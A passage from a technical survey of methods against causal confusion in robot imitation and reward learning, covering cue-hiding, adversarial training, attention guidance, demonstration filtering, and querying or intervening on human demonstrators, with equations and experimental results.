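which is lowest when both weights are 1/3. The policy now relies on the cue exactly as much as on the cause. If nine other objects are each as informative as the cue, every weight becomes 1/11 and the cue accounts for only a tenth of the prediction. Dropout therefore dilutes a cue, and it works best when the image contains many other signs of the right action.

OREO doesn't require anyone to name the cue, but it relies on the cue looking different from the things the policy needs. It therefore suits a brake indicator or a scoreboard, but not the tap in the staff kitchen, where the cue is a spoon touching a cup and the robot needs to see both. The method also hides the ball in Pong as often as it hides the score. With only five demonstrations, it did no better than simpler kinds of dropout, possibly because the network that assigns the codes needs more data.

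Most of these results involve a planted digit, but Park and colleagues also found a natural cue in ordinary Pong. A policy cloned from the usual screen used the score to predict the expert's actions, and it played badly whether or not the score was visible. A policy trained with the score masked played well in both cases. OREO also outperformed the other methods on the unaltered games. In the driving simulator CARLA, without a planted cue, OREO raised the share of successful trips from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on full routes with traffic.

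### Removing a cue from the representation

Wen and colleagues wanted to keep the earlier observation for the information about speed but prevent the policy from using it to copy the previous action. They split the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the observations into a list of numbers $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which predicts the action $a_t$ from that list. A third network, the adversary $D$, tries to work out the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from $e_t$. Training solves

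$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\ \mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)+\lambda K(e_t)-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D(e_t,a_t),a_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a prediction error. The first term rewards good predictions of the next action. The last term rewards the encoder when the adversary fails. The middle term, $K$, is an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information of any kind $e_t$ carries.

The adversary also receives the current action. In the earlier example of a car at a red light, the previous action differs from the current one in only one frame, so an encoder that hid the previous action completely would also hide most of what predicts the current one. But an adversary that receives the current action can predict from the driver pressing the throttle now that the driver was pressing it a moment ago. It benefits from $e_t$ only in the frame where the driver switches from brake to throttle. Training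 therefore pushes the encoder to hide the previous action only where it would mislead the policy.

| Average reward | Plain cloning | Full method | Adversary not given the current action | Bottleneck only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 1,629 | 2,030 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 322 | 473 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 607 | 638 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −55 | −70 | −10 |
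| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 1,310 | 962 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 795 | 1,260 | 1,336 |

The full method beat plain cloning in all six tasks. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the bottleneck alone accounted for most or all of the improvement, even though it contains no information about which cue to remove. The adversary made a much bigger difference in Hopper.

In Hopper, the policy trained with the adversary but no bottleneck had an average reward of 683, compared with 293 for plain cloning, even though its error in predicting the expert's next action was more than ten times as large. Choosing between them by prediction error on held-out data would have favoured plain cloning, the worse policy.

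Wen and colleagues' method depends on knowing that the previous action is the cue the policy wrongly relies on. They didn't add this cue, but they hid the velocities, which made a second observation necessary. All six tasks used joint positions as input. In experiments with images, the improvement wasn't significant.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, use an adversary against the kind of error that Xing and colleagues found in π0, where the policy worked out its task from the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction. In their method, task scrubbing, a small classifier looks at the visual features and guesses which task the robot is doing. Let $\phi$ be the classifier's parameters and $\theta$ those of the visual part of the policy. With learning rate $\eta$, each training step makes the changes

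$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta w\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial\phi},\qquad
\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}}{\partial\theta}-w\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta}\right).$$

The classifier learns to recognise the task. The minus sign inside the second bracket is the gradient reversal, which changes the visual features to make the task harder to recognise. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the reversal relative to learning the actions.

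Gerigk and colleagues trained policies on pairs of tasks in which a visual cue always matched the instruction, then tested them with the cues swapped. The cue was the viewpoint in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and the background colour in RoboTwin, another simulator. A real two-armed robot was told to put a cup on the left or the right, and the cues were the cup's colour and a blue towel in the background. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model, SmolVLA-V1 is a version built on an older image-and-text model, and π0.5 is a successor to π0. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts without scrubbing, then with it.

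| Test and model | Success when cue and instruction disagree | Attempted the task the cue indicated | Success when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| LIBERO, π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| RoboTwin, SmolVLA | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
| RoboTwin, π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |
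| Real robot, SmolVLA | 47.5 → 92.5 | 27.5 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |
| Real robot, SmolVLA-V1 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |

These effects are large and also appeared on the real robot, although Gerigk and colleagues trained only one policy per condition there. The method was least reliable with π0.5. In LIBERO, it worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the policy still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. Scrubbed π0.5 policies also became considerably worse at the original task in both simulators.

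The results for discordant cases, where the cue and the instruction disagree, are probably somewhat inflated. Gerigk and colleagues chose $w$ separately for each model and simulator by trying values in one training run and looking partly at success on discordant cases. The chosen values ranged from 0.175 to 12. Someone with only the original recordings would have no discordant cases to tune on, and Gerigk and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose $w$ without them.

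The cue remains in the visual features after scrubbing, and a simple classifier could still use them to identify the task. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the policy relies on the instruction instead because the reversed gradient keeps changing how the features represent the task, while the instruction stays the same and is easier to learn from. Consistent with this, the instruction's influence on the policy's internal representation of the action rose sharply during training.

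Task labels, like the constraining sets for classifiers, let engineers suppress a difference without specifying what it is. But using them this way assumes that the picture shouldn't reveal the task, which was reasonable in these tests because both tasks in a pair used similar objects. If a kitchen robot learned to make tea and to wash up, the kettle and the dirty plates would reveal the task, and scrubbing might disturb features the robot needs to handle them. Gerigk and colleagues tested only two tasks at a time, always with planted cues. Their method also wouldn't affect the spoon tap, because a habit that appears in every clip of a single task doesn't help a classifier tell tasks apart.

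### Directing the policy's attention

A pretrained model can also supply outside knowledge about which objects matter. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) give a vision-language model a sample of frames from each demonstration and prompt it to describe the task and list the objects that might appear. An object detector then finds and tracks those objects. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model uses the frame and the expert's action to pick the objects that matter for that action. For instance, it should pick a pedestrian on the road but usually not one on the pavement.

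The result is a saliency map $g_t$, which gives each pixel an importance between 0 and 1. It has a bright spot at each important object and fainter, wider spots where those objects were in the last four frames. Gong and colleagues train the policy with

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}+\lambda\left\|(1-g_t)\odot\psi^2(o_t)\right\|_2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the ordinary cloning error, $\psi(o_t)$ measures how strongly the network responds to each part of the image, and $\odot$ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. The network pays a penalty for responding to anything outside the bright spots. The maps are necessary only during training.

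In CARLA, AutoFocus-IL raised the driving score, which combines progress and safety, from 47.8 to 62.4 on the training routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new routes. Gong and colleagues then added icons to the top of every image. A red circle showed that the car had just braked, and an arrow showed how it had just steered and accelerated. The icons reduced AutoFocus-IL's score to 44.7 on the training routes and 26.8 on new ones, though it was still the highest of the methods compared. The penalty made the policy less dependent on the icons but did not eliminate the dependence.

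Gong and colleagues trained separate policies on a real robot arm to lift a toy carrot and to pull a pot, each with and without irrelevant objects in the background. Across all four conditions, plain cloning succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts and AutoFocus-IL in 28. With the irrelevant objects, plain cloning succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts and AutoFocus-IL in 13.

The engineer no longer has to know the cue, but the policy now depends on the vision-language model's selection of what matters. That selection can become outdated within a clip. If a pedestrian steps off the pavement while the set of visible objects stays the same, the selection stays the same too, and training may suppress what the driver is about to respond to. A saliency map also marks only locations, so it can't separate a habit from the task when both happen in the same place. In the tea clips, it would correctly highlight the spoon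 and the cup, but the tap happens where they meet.

Gerigk and colleagues tried a much cruder method, which penalizes the action part of a policy for its total attention to the image. This worked fairly well for SmolVLA. But π0 still attempted the task indicated by the viewpoint in 68% of discordant LIBERO trials and succeeded in only 3%, even though the instruction now had far more influence by their internal measure. Evidently, even a small amount of attention to the image can carry enough information for a policy to choose the wrong task.

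### Leaving out demonstrations

Sometimes the recordings include demonstrations where the habit and the goal don't occur together, but too few to outweigh the rest. Leaving out some of the others can then weaken the correlation between habit and goal. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) chooses which demonstrations to leave out by running the trained policy repeatedly and estimating how each demonstration affected the results.

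Their method gives an attempt $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The influence $I$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ if training gave slightly more weight to the demonstrator's action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose that, averaged over the steps, extra weight on one demonstration adds 2 units to the likelihood of the actions in a failed attempt and 0.5 to those in a successful one. Its score is (−2 + 0.5)/2 = −0.75, which makes it a candidate for removal. The calculation uses estimated influences, so it doesn't require a new policy for every demonstration.

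Agia and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to pull a book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, the robot could pull it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, it had to pull vertically so that the upper book didn't fall.

| Demonstrations | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

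Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull. The original policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even with another book on top, and it succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts. The method identified the horizontal pulls in front of a white background as the harmful demonstrations, and after filtering, the policy succeeded in 84%. Dropping 40 of those 60 demonstrations would leave equal numbers of each kind of pull with a white background, so the background would no longer favour either.

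Another method did worse because it introduced a new causal error. It trained a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and the classifier apparently treated the book on top as the cause of failure, since the failures happened when that book was there. Discarding demonstrations with a second book would remove the discordant cases the policy needs. Methods that prefer smooth, consistent demonstrations didn't help either, because the horizontal pulls were smoother.

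Influence scores can also help when a common strategy in the demonstrations works only under the original conditions. In another experiment, demonstrators slid a box under a shelf in 80 demonstrations and first picked it up and moved it in 40. When Agia and colleagues changed the distribution of weight inside the box, the original policy kept sliding it and failed every time. After they used the scores to choose demonstrations, the success rate was between 84% and 88%, even though the method was given only failures.

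The method doesn't require anyone to identify the background as a cue, but a person or sensor must judge 25 attempts, including some in situations where the cue misleads the policy. In the bookshelf experiment, the background was a planted cue, all the tests used a white background, and the recordings included 20 demonstrations that contradicted the cue. If every tea clip contains a tap, selecting among the clips cannot remove it. Leaving out data can also make the policy worse, as removing almost any demonstration did on one simulated task.

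### Teaching the policy to remember more

Some recent work recommends strengthening a policy's use of the past instead of hiding the past from it. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and remove noise step by step to produce a short sequence of actions, often depended too little on their past actions. The researchers trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, so that it would retain information about them. Together with a faster training procedure, this tripled the performance of policies with long histories across four real and six simulated tasks.

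This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues, who train an encoder to make the previous action harder to recover, but whether a policy should use its past depends on what the current view leaves out. Tea looks the same with or without sugar, so a robot that has to add one spoonful must remember whether it has done so to choose its next action. By contrast, a car's recent braking is only correlated with its next action, and is no reason to keep braking when the light has just turned green.

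The expert's behaviour can serve as a reference for how much a policy's actions should depend on its earlier ones. In Wen and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, the adversary and the bottleneck made the policy's next action harder to predict from its earlier ones. The prediction error rose from 0.030 to 0.054, closer to the expert's 0.098. In Walker2d, it rose from 0.0046 to 0.031, past the expert's 0.025. Torne and colleagues start from policies with too little dependence and increase it. Both recommendations can be right because they correct opposite errors, and applying either one to the wrong policy could make it worse.

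Torne and colleagues' policies retain the past actions that a copycat policy would need. Their success suggests that a policy can hold this information without letting it dictate what the policy does. Similarly, the scrubbed policies followed the instruction even though their visual features still revealed the cue. However, Torne and colleagues were testing whether policies could use long histories, and they planted no cue that would let them measure copying.

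Predicting past actions may also explain less of the improvement than it first appeared to. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that policies trained this way didn't always succeed with long histories. Torne and colleagues had first trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then frozen it, which they presented as a way to save time. In the later experiments, freezing this part also helped, alone or combined with predicting past actions, though not in every task. These experiments used a different network design, so they don't exactly replicate the original work.

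A robot making tea could make both errors at once. It might lose track of whether it has already added sugar, and also keep stirring just because it was stirring a moment ago. Training it to predict all its past actions would help with the sugar but might encourage the stirring. An adversary aimed at the previous action would discourage the stirring but wouldn't help the robot keep track of the sugar.

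## Which tests and questions reveal the true cause?

Hiding inputs or dropping demonstrations can reduce a learner's reliance on a cue, but it adds no evidence about whether the cue matters. A learner that can act or ask someone questions can create cases its recordings lack, where following the cue and pursuing the goal would lead to different actions.

### One network for every set of causes

If each of an observation's $n$ features either influences the expert or doesn't, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act on any of these sets, then search for the right one.

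They write a set as a list $G$ of $n$ ones and zeros. For each training example they draw a list at random, with every list equally likely, and multiply the features $X$ by it, which turns every feature outside the set into zero. The network $f_\phi$ receives the result together with $G$ itself, so it can tell a hidden feature from one that happens to be zero. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_G\left[\ell\big(f_\phi([X\odot G,\,G]),A\big)\right],$$

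where $A$ is the expert's action and $\ell$ is the prediction error. Ordinary dropout produces one policy that spreads its reliance over many inputs. Here the network learns a separate policy $\pi_G$ for each set, and fixing $G$ selects one of them.

One way to search is to act. The robot draws a set, follows its policy for an episode and records the total reward. It can't try every set, because the 30 features that de Haan and colleagues used for Pong allow about a billion. They instead give each feature a weight $w_i$ and draw sets from

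$$p(G)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(w_i/\tau)^{G_i}\,\big(1-\sigma(w_i/\tau)\big)^{1-G_i}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a weight into a probability, and $\tau$ controls how often the search tries sets that look unpromising. After every episode, a linear regression of the rewards on the sets updates the weights, so a feature gains weight if episodes that used it earned higher rewards. With $\tau=1$, the search would include features with weights of 2, −2 and 0 about 88%, 12% and 50% of the time. For thirty features, the search needs only thirty weights instead of a probability for each of about a billion sets, but it ignores interactions between features.

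The other way is to ask the expert. The robot collects situations by acting under randomly drawn sets, then scores each situation by how much the policies disagree about it:

$$D(X)=\mathbb{E}_G\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_G(X),\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is the average of all the policies and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. If every policy brakes with probability 0.9, the score is zero, and the expert's answer couldn't help to choose between them. If half of them brake with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the score is 0.37. The expert says what they would do in the situations with the highest scores, and the search then favours the sets whose policies best predict those answers.

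### Acting, asking and their costs

On MountainCar and Hopper, where the researchers had added the previous action as a misleading cue, the search by acting found the true causes and left out the cue. After tens of episodes, its rewards approached those of a policy that had never received the cue. Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, GAIL, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The comparison somewhat favors the search, which learns from the task's true reward while GAIL does not.

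Asking the expert also identified the right causes on both tasks, though the resulting policies recovered only part of the lost reward. De Haan and colleagues compared this version with DAgger, a widely used method from 2011. In DAgger, the current policy acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and those answers join the training data for the next policy. This corrects mistakes where they occur, without searching for a common reason behind them. DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The search needs far fewer because it uses the answers only to choose among policies it has already trained.

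Asking the expert questions didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward, as it was for the copycat policies. Acting in the games worked better. On Pong and UpNDown, it made the policy perform as well as one trained without the planted digit, and on Enduro it helped considerably.

The search assumes that each input describes one aspect of the scene. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress the images into 30 or 50 such inputs, and this step alone lowered performance somewhat. To check the result in Pong, they set the inputs that the search had rejected to random values and converted the inputs back into pictures. The digit changed, but the ball and paddles stayed where they were.

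They also tested what happens without such a separation, by mixing the three inputs of MountainCar so that each new input contained some of the position, some of the speed and some of the previous action. The average reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes of acting, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 questions. No subset of the mixed inputs contains the causes without the cue, so even a perfect search could not find a correct one. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park and colleagues gave the method 100 episodes of practice on each of six Atari games with a digit added to the image. It improved slightly but mostly scored below their own method, which hides whole objects. They attribute this to the difficulty of separating an image into independent parts.

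### Three suspects and eight sets

Suppose a robot is learning when to lift a cup by watching someone make tea. Its engineers suspect three cues: the tea has brewed, the spoon has touched the rim, and the handle points to the right. Any combination of these cues, including none, could be the true set of causes, so there are eight possible sets. If the tea maker lifts the cup when, and only when, every cause in the true set is present, the engineers can identify that set with three questions. Each question asks whether the tea maker would lift the cup with a different cue missing and the other two present. If the answer is no, the missing cue is a cause.

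| Tea brewed? | Rim touched? | Handle to the right? | "Would you lift it?" | Sets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | No, so brewing is a cause | 4 |
| yes | no | yes | Yes, so the touch is not | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | Yes, so the handle is not | 1 |

Two questions couldn't always identify the true set of cues, because two yes-or-no answers distinguish at most four sets. Asking about a cup with all three cues present would be useless, since every set predicts the same answer. The clips show only this kind of cup at the moment of lifting. The number of questions needed also depends on the assumption about how causes combine. If the tea maker might follow any rule, there are 256 possible rules for three cues, and the engineers would have to ask about all eight combinations.

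People also make mistakes. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, three questions identify the right set only 73% of the time (0.9³). Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to 92%, but takes nine questions. Repeating each question until one answer leads by two is more efficient, since it takes about seven questions on average and gives the right set 96% of the time. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but someone who wrongly believes that they always wait for the tea to brew will give the same wrong answer however often the robot asks.

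### What each kind of question can separate

The robot can learn from these answers what makes the tea maker lift the cup, but it needs a different kind of question to learn whether anyone wants the spoon tapped.

| Question | What the answer can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What would you do here? | Possible causes of the person's action | Whether the action is only a habit |
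| Which of these two clips is better? | Goals that rank the clips differently | Which of the differences mattered |
| Which feature mattered most? | The features on which the clips differ | How that feature should count |
| Why? | Reasons that nobody listed in advance | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
| What about this imagined case? | Combinations that have never occurred | Whether the person would judge a real case the same way |

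Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a feature question to each comparison. A person picks the better of two simulated drives and then says which feature was most responsible, from a list of seven that includes speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. If $\theta_f$ is the weight of feature $f$ and $\Delta_f$ is the size of the difference between the two drives on that feature, the model of the answer is

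$$P(f)=\frac{e^{\beta\theta_f\Delta_f}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\theta_i\Delta_i}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable person.

Suppose a tea drinker prefers a clip with hotter tea and a tap to one with cooler tea and no tap. The choice fits a liking for heat and a liking for taps equally well. Now suppose the clips differ by one unit on each feature, $\beta$ is 1, and the person gives one feature a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 0. When asked which feature mattered, someone who cares about heat says "heat" 95% of the time, and someone who cares about taps says it 5% of the time. The answer "heat" therefore favors a liking for heat by about 20:1, whereas the comparison alone gave 1:1.

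Basu and colleagues asked ten people 20 questions of each type, learned a reward from each set of answers, and showed them the resulting drives in ten new situations. People chose the drive based on feature questions 74% of the time. Each feature question had two parts, so the learner also received up to twice as many answers. In a pilot study, people made more consistent comparisons when a feature question came with them, possibly because the method picks pairs that differ in few respects, which are easier to judge.

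A feature question works only if people can name the features, as Basu and colleagues point out. The answer also identifies which feature mattered but not how it mattered. In the feeding task, a person who answers "the distance from the spoon to the mouth" has named the right feature, but the answer fits both the signed and the absolute distance. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features are irrelevant so that engineers can remove them, but this would fail here for the same reason.

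### Giving reasons in words

A person who can say why doesn't need a list of features. The method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, called ReCouPLe, uses short written reasons such as "the cube is larger". A pretrained language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, $u$, and the description of the task into another, $g$. A trainable network turns each clip into a list $h$ of the same length, and the clip's reward is the product $h\cdot g$. ReCouPLe splits the clip's numbers into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

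$$h_\parallel=\frac{h\cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u,\qquad h_\perp=h-h_\parallel.$$

This also splits the reward, into $r_\parallel=h_\parallel\cdot g$ and $r_\perp=h_\perp\cdot g$. Training fits the person's choices with $r_\parallel$ alone, using the usual Bradley–Terry formula. In the stricter of two versions, it adds the penalty

$$\big(r_\perp(A)-r_\perp(B)\big)^2,$$

so that nothing outside the stated reason can account for the choice between clips A and B. A further term stops the reason from absorbing the whole reward.

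Suppose the reason is $u=(1,0)$, the task is $g=(1,1)$, and the network represents the preferred clip as (2, 3) and the other as (1, 0). The part of the reward due to the reason is 2 for the preferred clip and 1 for the other, and the remainder is 3 and 0. The penalty is the squared difference between the remainders, 3² = 9. Training reduces it by bringing the clips' second numbers, which might represent colour, closer together.

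The main test used four tasks in which a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The table shows how often rewards learned from camera images correctly ranked new pairs of clips with the colours swapped.

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
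| Comparisons, all four tasks together | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Reasons as an additional thing to predict | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Every method trained on all four tasks also received a description that named the larger cube, but the methods without reasons still relied partly on colour. When the inputs were exact positions and colours instead of images, ReCouPLe's advantage was smaller, and on the pulling task it did worse than comparisons alone (86.0% against 90.7%).

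The reasons alone probably don't reveal the true cause here. The language model was never shown a cube, so the network can't learn what size looks like from the phrase "the cube is larger". In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network could align redness with the direction of the reason without penalty. It can't do so when the same reason also applies to tasks where the larger cube is blue. The tasks together already contain the evidence against color, and the shared reason connects it.

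Reasons take effort to collect, but ReCouPLe doesn't need one for every comparison. With two training tasks, it ranked 82.0% of the colour-swapped picking clips correctly when every comparison had a reason and 78.3% when only a quarter did. Joint training without reasons ranked 60.0% correctly. Using sixteen phrasings of the reason raised ReCouPLe's figure to 86.7%. However, a program wrote all the reasons, and they were always true.

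### Asking about things that haven't happened

A comparison can separate two goals only if some available clip makes them disagree. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, get round this by inventing the clips. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the world responds to actions. It then searches for an imaginary sequence of events $\xi$ that maximises

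$$J(\xi)+\lambda\log p(\xi),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a person's verdict would be, $p$ is how likely the sequence is according to the world model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward is trained on the labels.

The method uses four versions of $J$. The first selects sequences on which several separately trained reward networks disagree, measured in much the same way as de Haan and colleagues' disagreement score. The second selects sequences with the highest predicted reward, to catch behaviour whose predicted reward is too high. The third selects sequences with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger, and the fourth selects sequences unlike those in earlier questions.

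The search for high predicted reward is the most interesting of these for the tea robot. It may produce a clip of a robot turning an empty cup or rolling out of view, and anyone who sees the clip can label the behaviour useless before a real robot has practised it.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simulated agent that had to reach one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. In training the agent started next to the goal, so it rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used only questions about real attempts from the training setting did not learn to recognise any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

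How realistic the questions should be depends on the task. In the trap task, the method had to be able to generate positions that the agent couldn't have reached from its starting point. In a car-racing game, sequences that were plausible under the world model worked best. The labels in all these experiments came from a program that had access to the true reward and could interpret any picture. People shown a blurred, unrealistic picture of a kitchen may not know what they are judging.

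### Choosing the next question

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) study how to choose questions when the clips are already fixed. In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal on a grid. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. Most clips are good, and an agent that walks straight to the goal stops there, so calm water predicts success. A learned reward that scores calm water highly will favour an agent that stands still anywhere.

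Their method keeps a ranked list of clips. To choose the next clip, it estimates how much the clip's place in the ranking would reduce the uncertainty about the reward network's weights $\theta$:

$$I=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(\theta\mid\text{rank})\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A person then compares the clip with a few others until its place is clear. The program works out the remaining comparisons by itself, because a clip that beats the fifth in the list also beats the sixth.

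With the same number of answers, Chen and colleagues' method earned a higher average reward than randomly chosen comparisons on all six tasks. The evidence is fairly weak, with $p$-values from 0.01 to 0.37 over five runs each. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, the learned policy failed twice with the full method and six times with random comparisons. Choosing informative pairs without the ranked list also led to six failures, so selection alone gave no measurable improvement. Random comparisons matched the full method's consistency when given 1,500 answers instead of 300.

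Wrong answers do more damage in a ranked list. If a program places a clip by first comparing it with the middle of a list of 30, one wrong answer can put the best clip below about 15 worse ones, and the derived comparisons with those clips will all be wrong. Chen and colleagues kept the error rate low and name sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

New clips don't necessarily make informative questions. Fifty rounds of new comparisons failed to repair Tien and colleagues' learned reward, but the procedure didn't select pairs on which plausible rewards would disagree. A few informative comparisons could easily have been outweighed by the many that any candidate reward already ranked correctly.

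### Changing the scene for the demonstrator

Sometimes the demonstrator can't answer questions but can repeat the task. Experimenters can usually choose the starting state of a demonstration, and Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that this can be enough to expose some false causes. They randomize the starting state and record the expert. For each observed feature, they check whether any part of the starting state affects both that feature and what the expert does soon afterwards. If no part does, the feature can't be a cause, and they hide it from the policy.

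This test works well at the start because the expert hasn't yet acted, so a brake indicator can't reflect an earlier decision to brake. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the method never hides a true cause, provided that causal relationships stay the same over time, the expert responds only to information from the underlying state, and the statistical tests are accurate. It may still keep some false causes. They applied it to two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a two-jointed arm.

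A new environment can also reveal what the demonstrator wants. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which uncertainty about the reward would cost a robot most:

$$\max_T\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the environment, $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in $T$ if the true reward is $R$, and $V^*_{R,T}$ is the highest value any policy could achieve there. The average is over the rewards that the learner still considers possible.

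Suppose the tea robot considers it equally likely that people want to make tea or to tap the cup, and either goal is worth 1 point. With china cups, the robot can do both, so it loses nothing whichever goal is right. With flimsy paper cups, which a tap knocks over, it has to choose and loses half a point on average. The rule therefore selects the paper cups, and the engineers watch what people do. They would learn nothing from a kitchen without water. The rule avoids it because nobody can make tea there, so the robot loses nothing by tapping.

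In a maze with three rewarding squares, the expert always went to the nearest, so more demonstrations in the same maze could never reveal the other two. By moving obstacles, the method located all three in three rounds of two demonstrations each. Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested it on harder simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations in total. The table shows how well new policies performed in environments the learner hadn't seen, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level.

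| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with continuous movement | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Variety in the environments alone explains most of the gain on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where random environments did at least as well as chosen ones. In the maze and on Swimmer, the choice of environments seems to matter. Habits can still mislead the method. If someone taps a paper cup without thinking and then mops up the spilled tea, the robot would infer that people want to tap the cup.

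### Causes that aren't on the list

All of these methods can choose only among explanations they can represent. Suppose the tea maker lifts the cup when a timer beeps, but the robot has no microphone. Shown two identical pictures of dark tea, the tea maker will say "lift it" to one and "not yet" to the other. A learner that allows for 10% wrong answers may attribute this to carelessness and become more confident that the tea's colour is the cause. It would do better to treat repeated contradictions as a sign that its explanations leave something out, and to let people answer "it depends on something else".

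In Basu and colleagues' simulations, letting people skip feature questions they were unsure about improved the learned reward. To the researchers' surprise, performance became much worse when the method also accounted for likely skips when choosing questions.

Methods that look for disagreement have a related weakness. If every reward network in a group has learned to assign reward to the tap, their predictions agree, so the search won't select it for a question. De Haan and colleagues' training avoids this for the features it receives, because it trains some policies without access to each one. ReQueST's search for high predicted reward also offers some protection because it doesn't depend on disagreement.

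### People's reports about themselves

Asking people why they did something assumes that they know the reason. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people instead cited differences in quality that didn't exist.

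Wu tested 50 people as they compared answers written by AI systems. After some choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, although that answer described Lucifer as a planet.

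This shows that a fluent, specific reason may have had nothing to do with the choice. ReCouPLe would build such a reason into the reward and penalise whatever had actually decided the choice. The result doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary preferences are wrong, since normal questionnaires don't swap the answers. The page also hid the original pair, and few people can have cared much about the texts.

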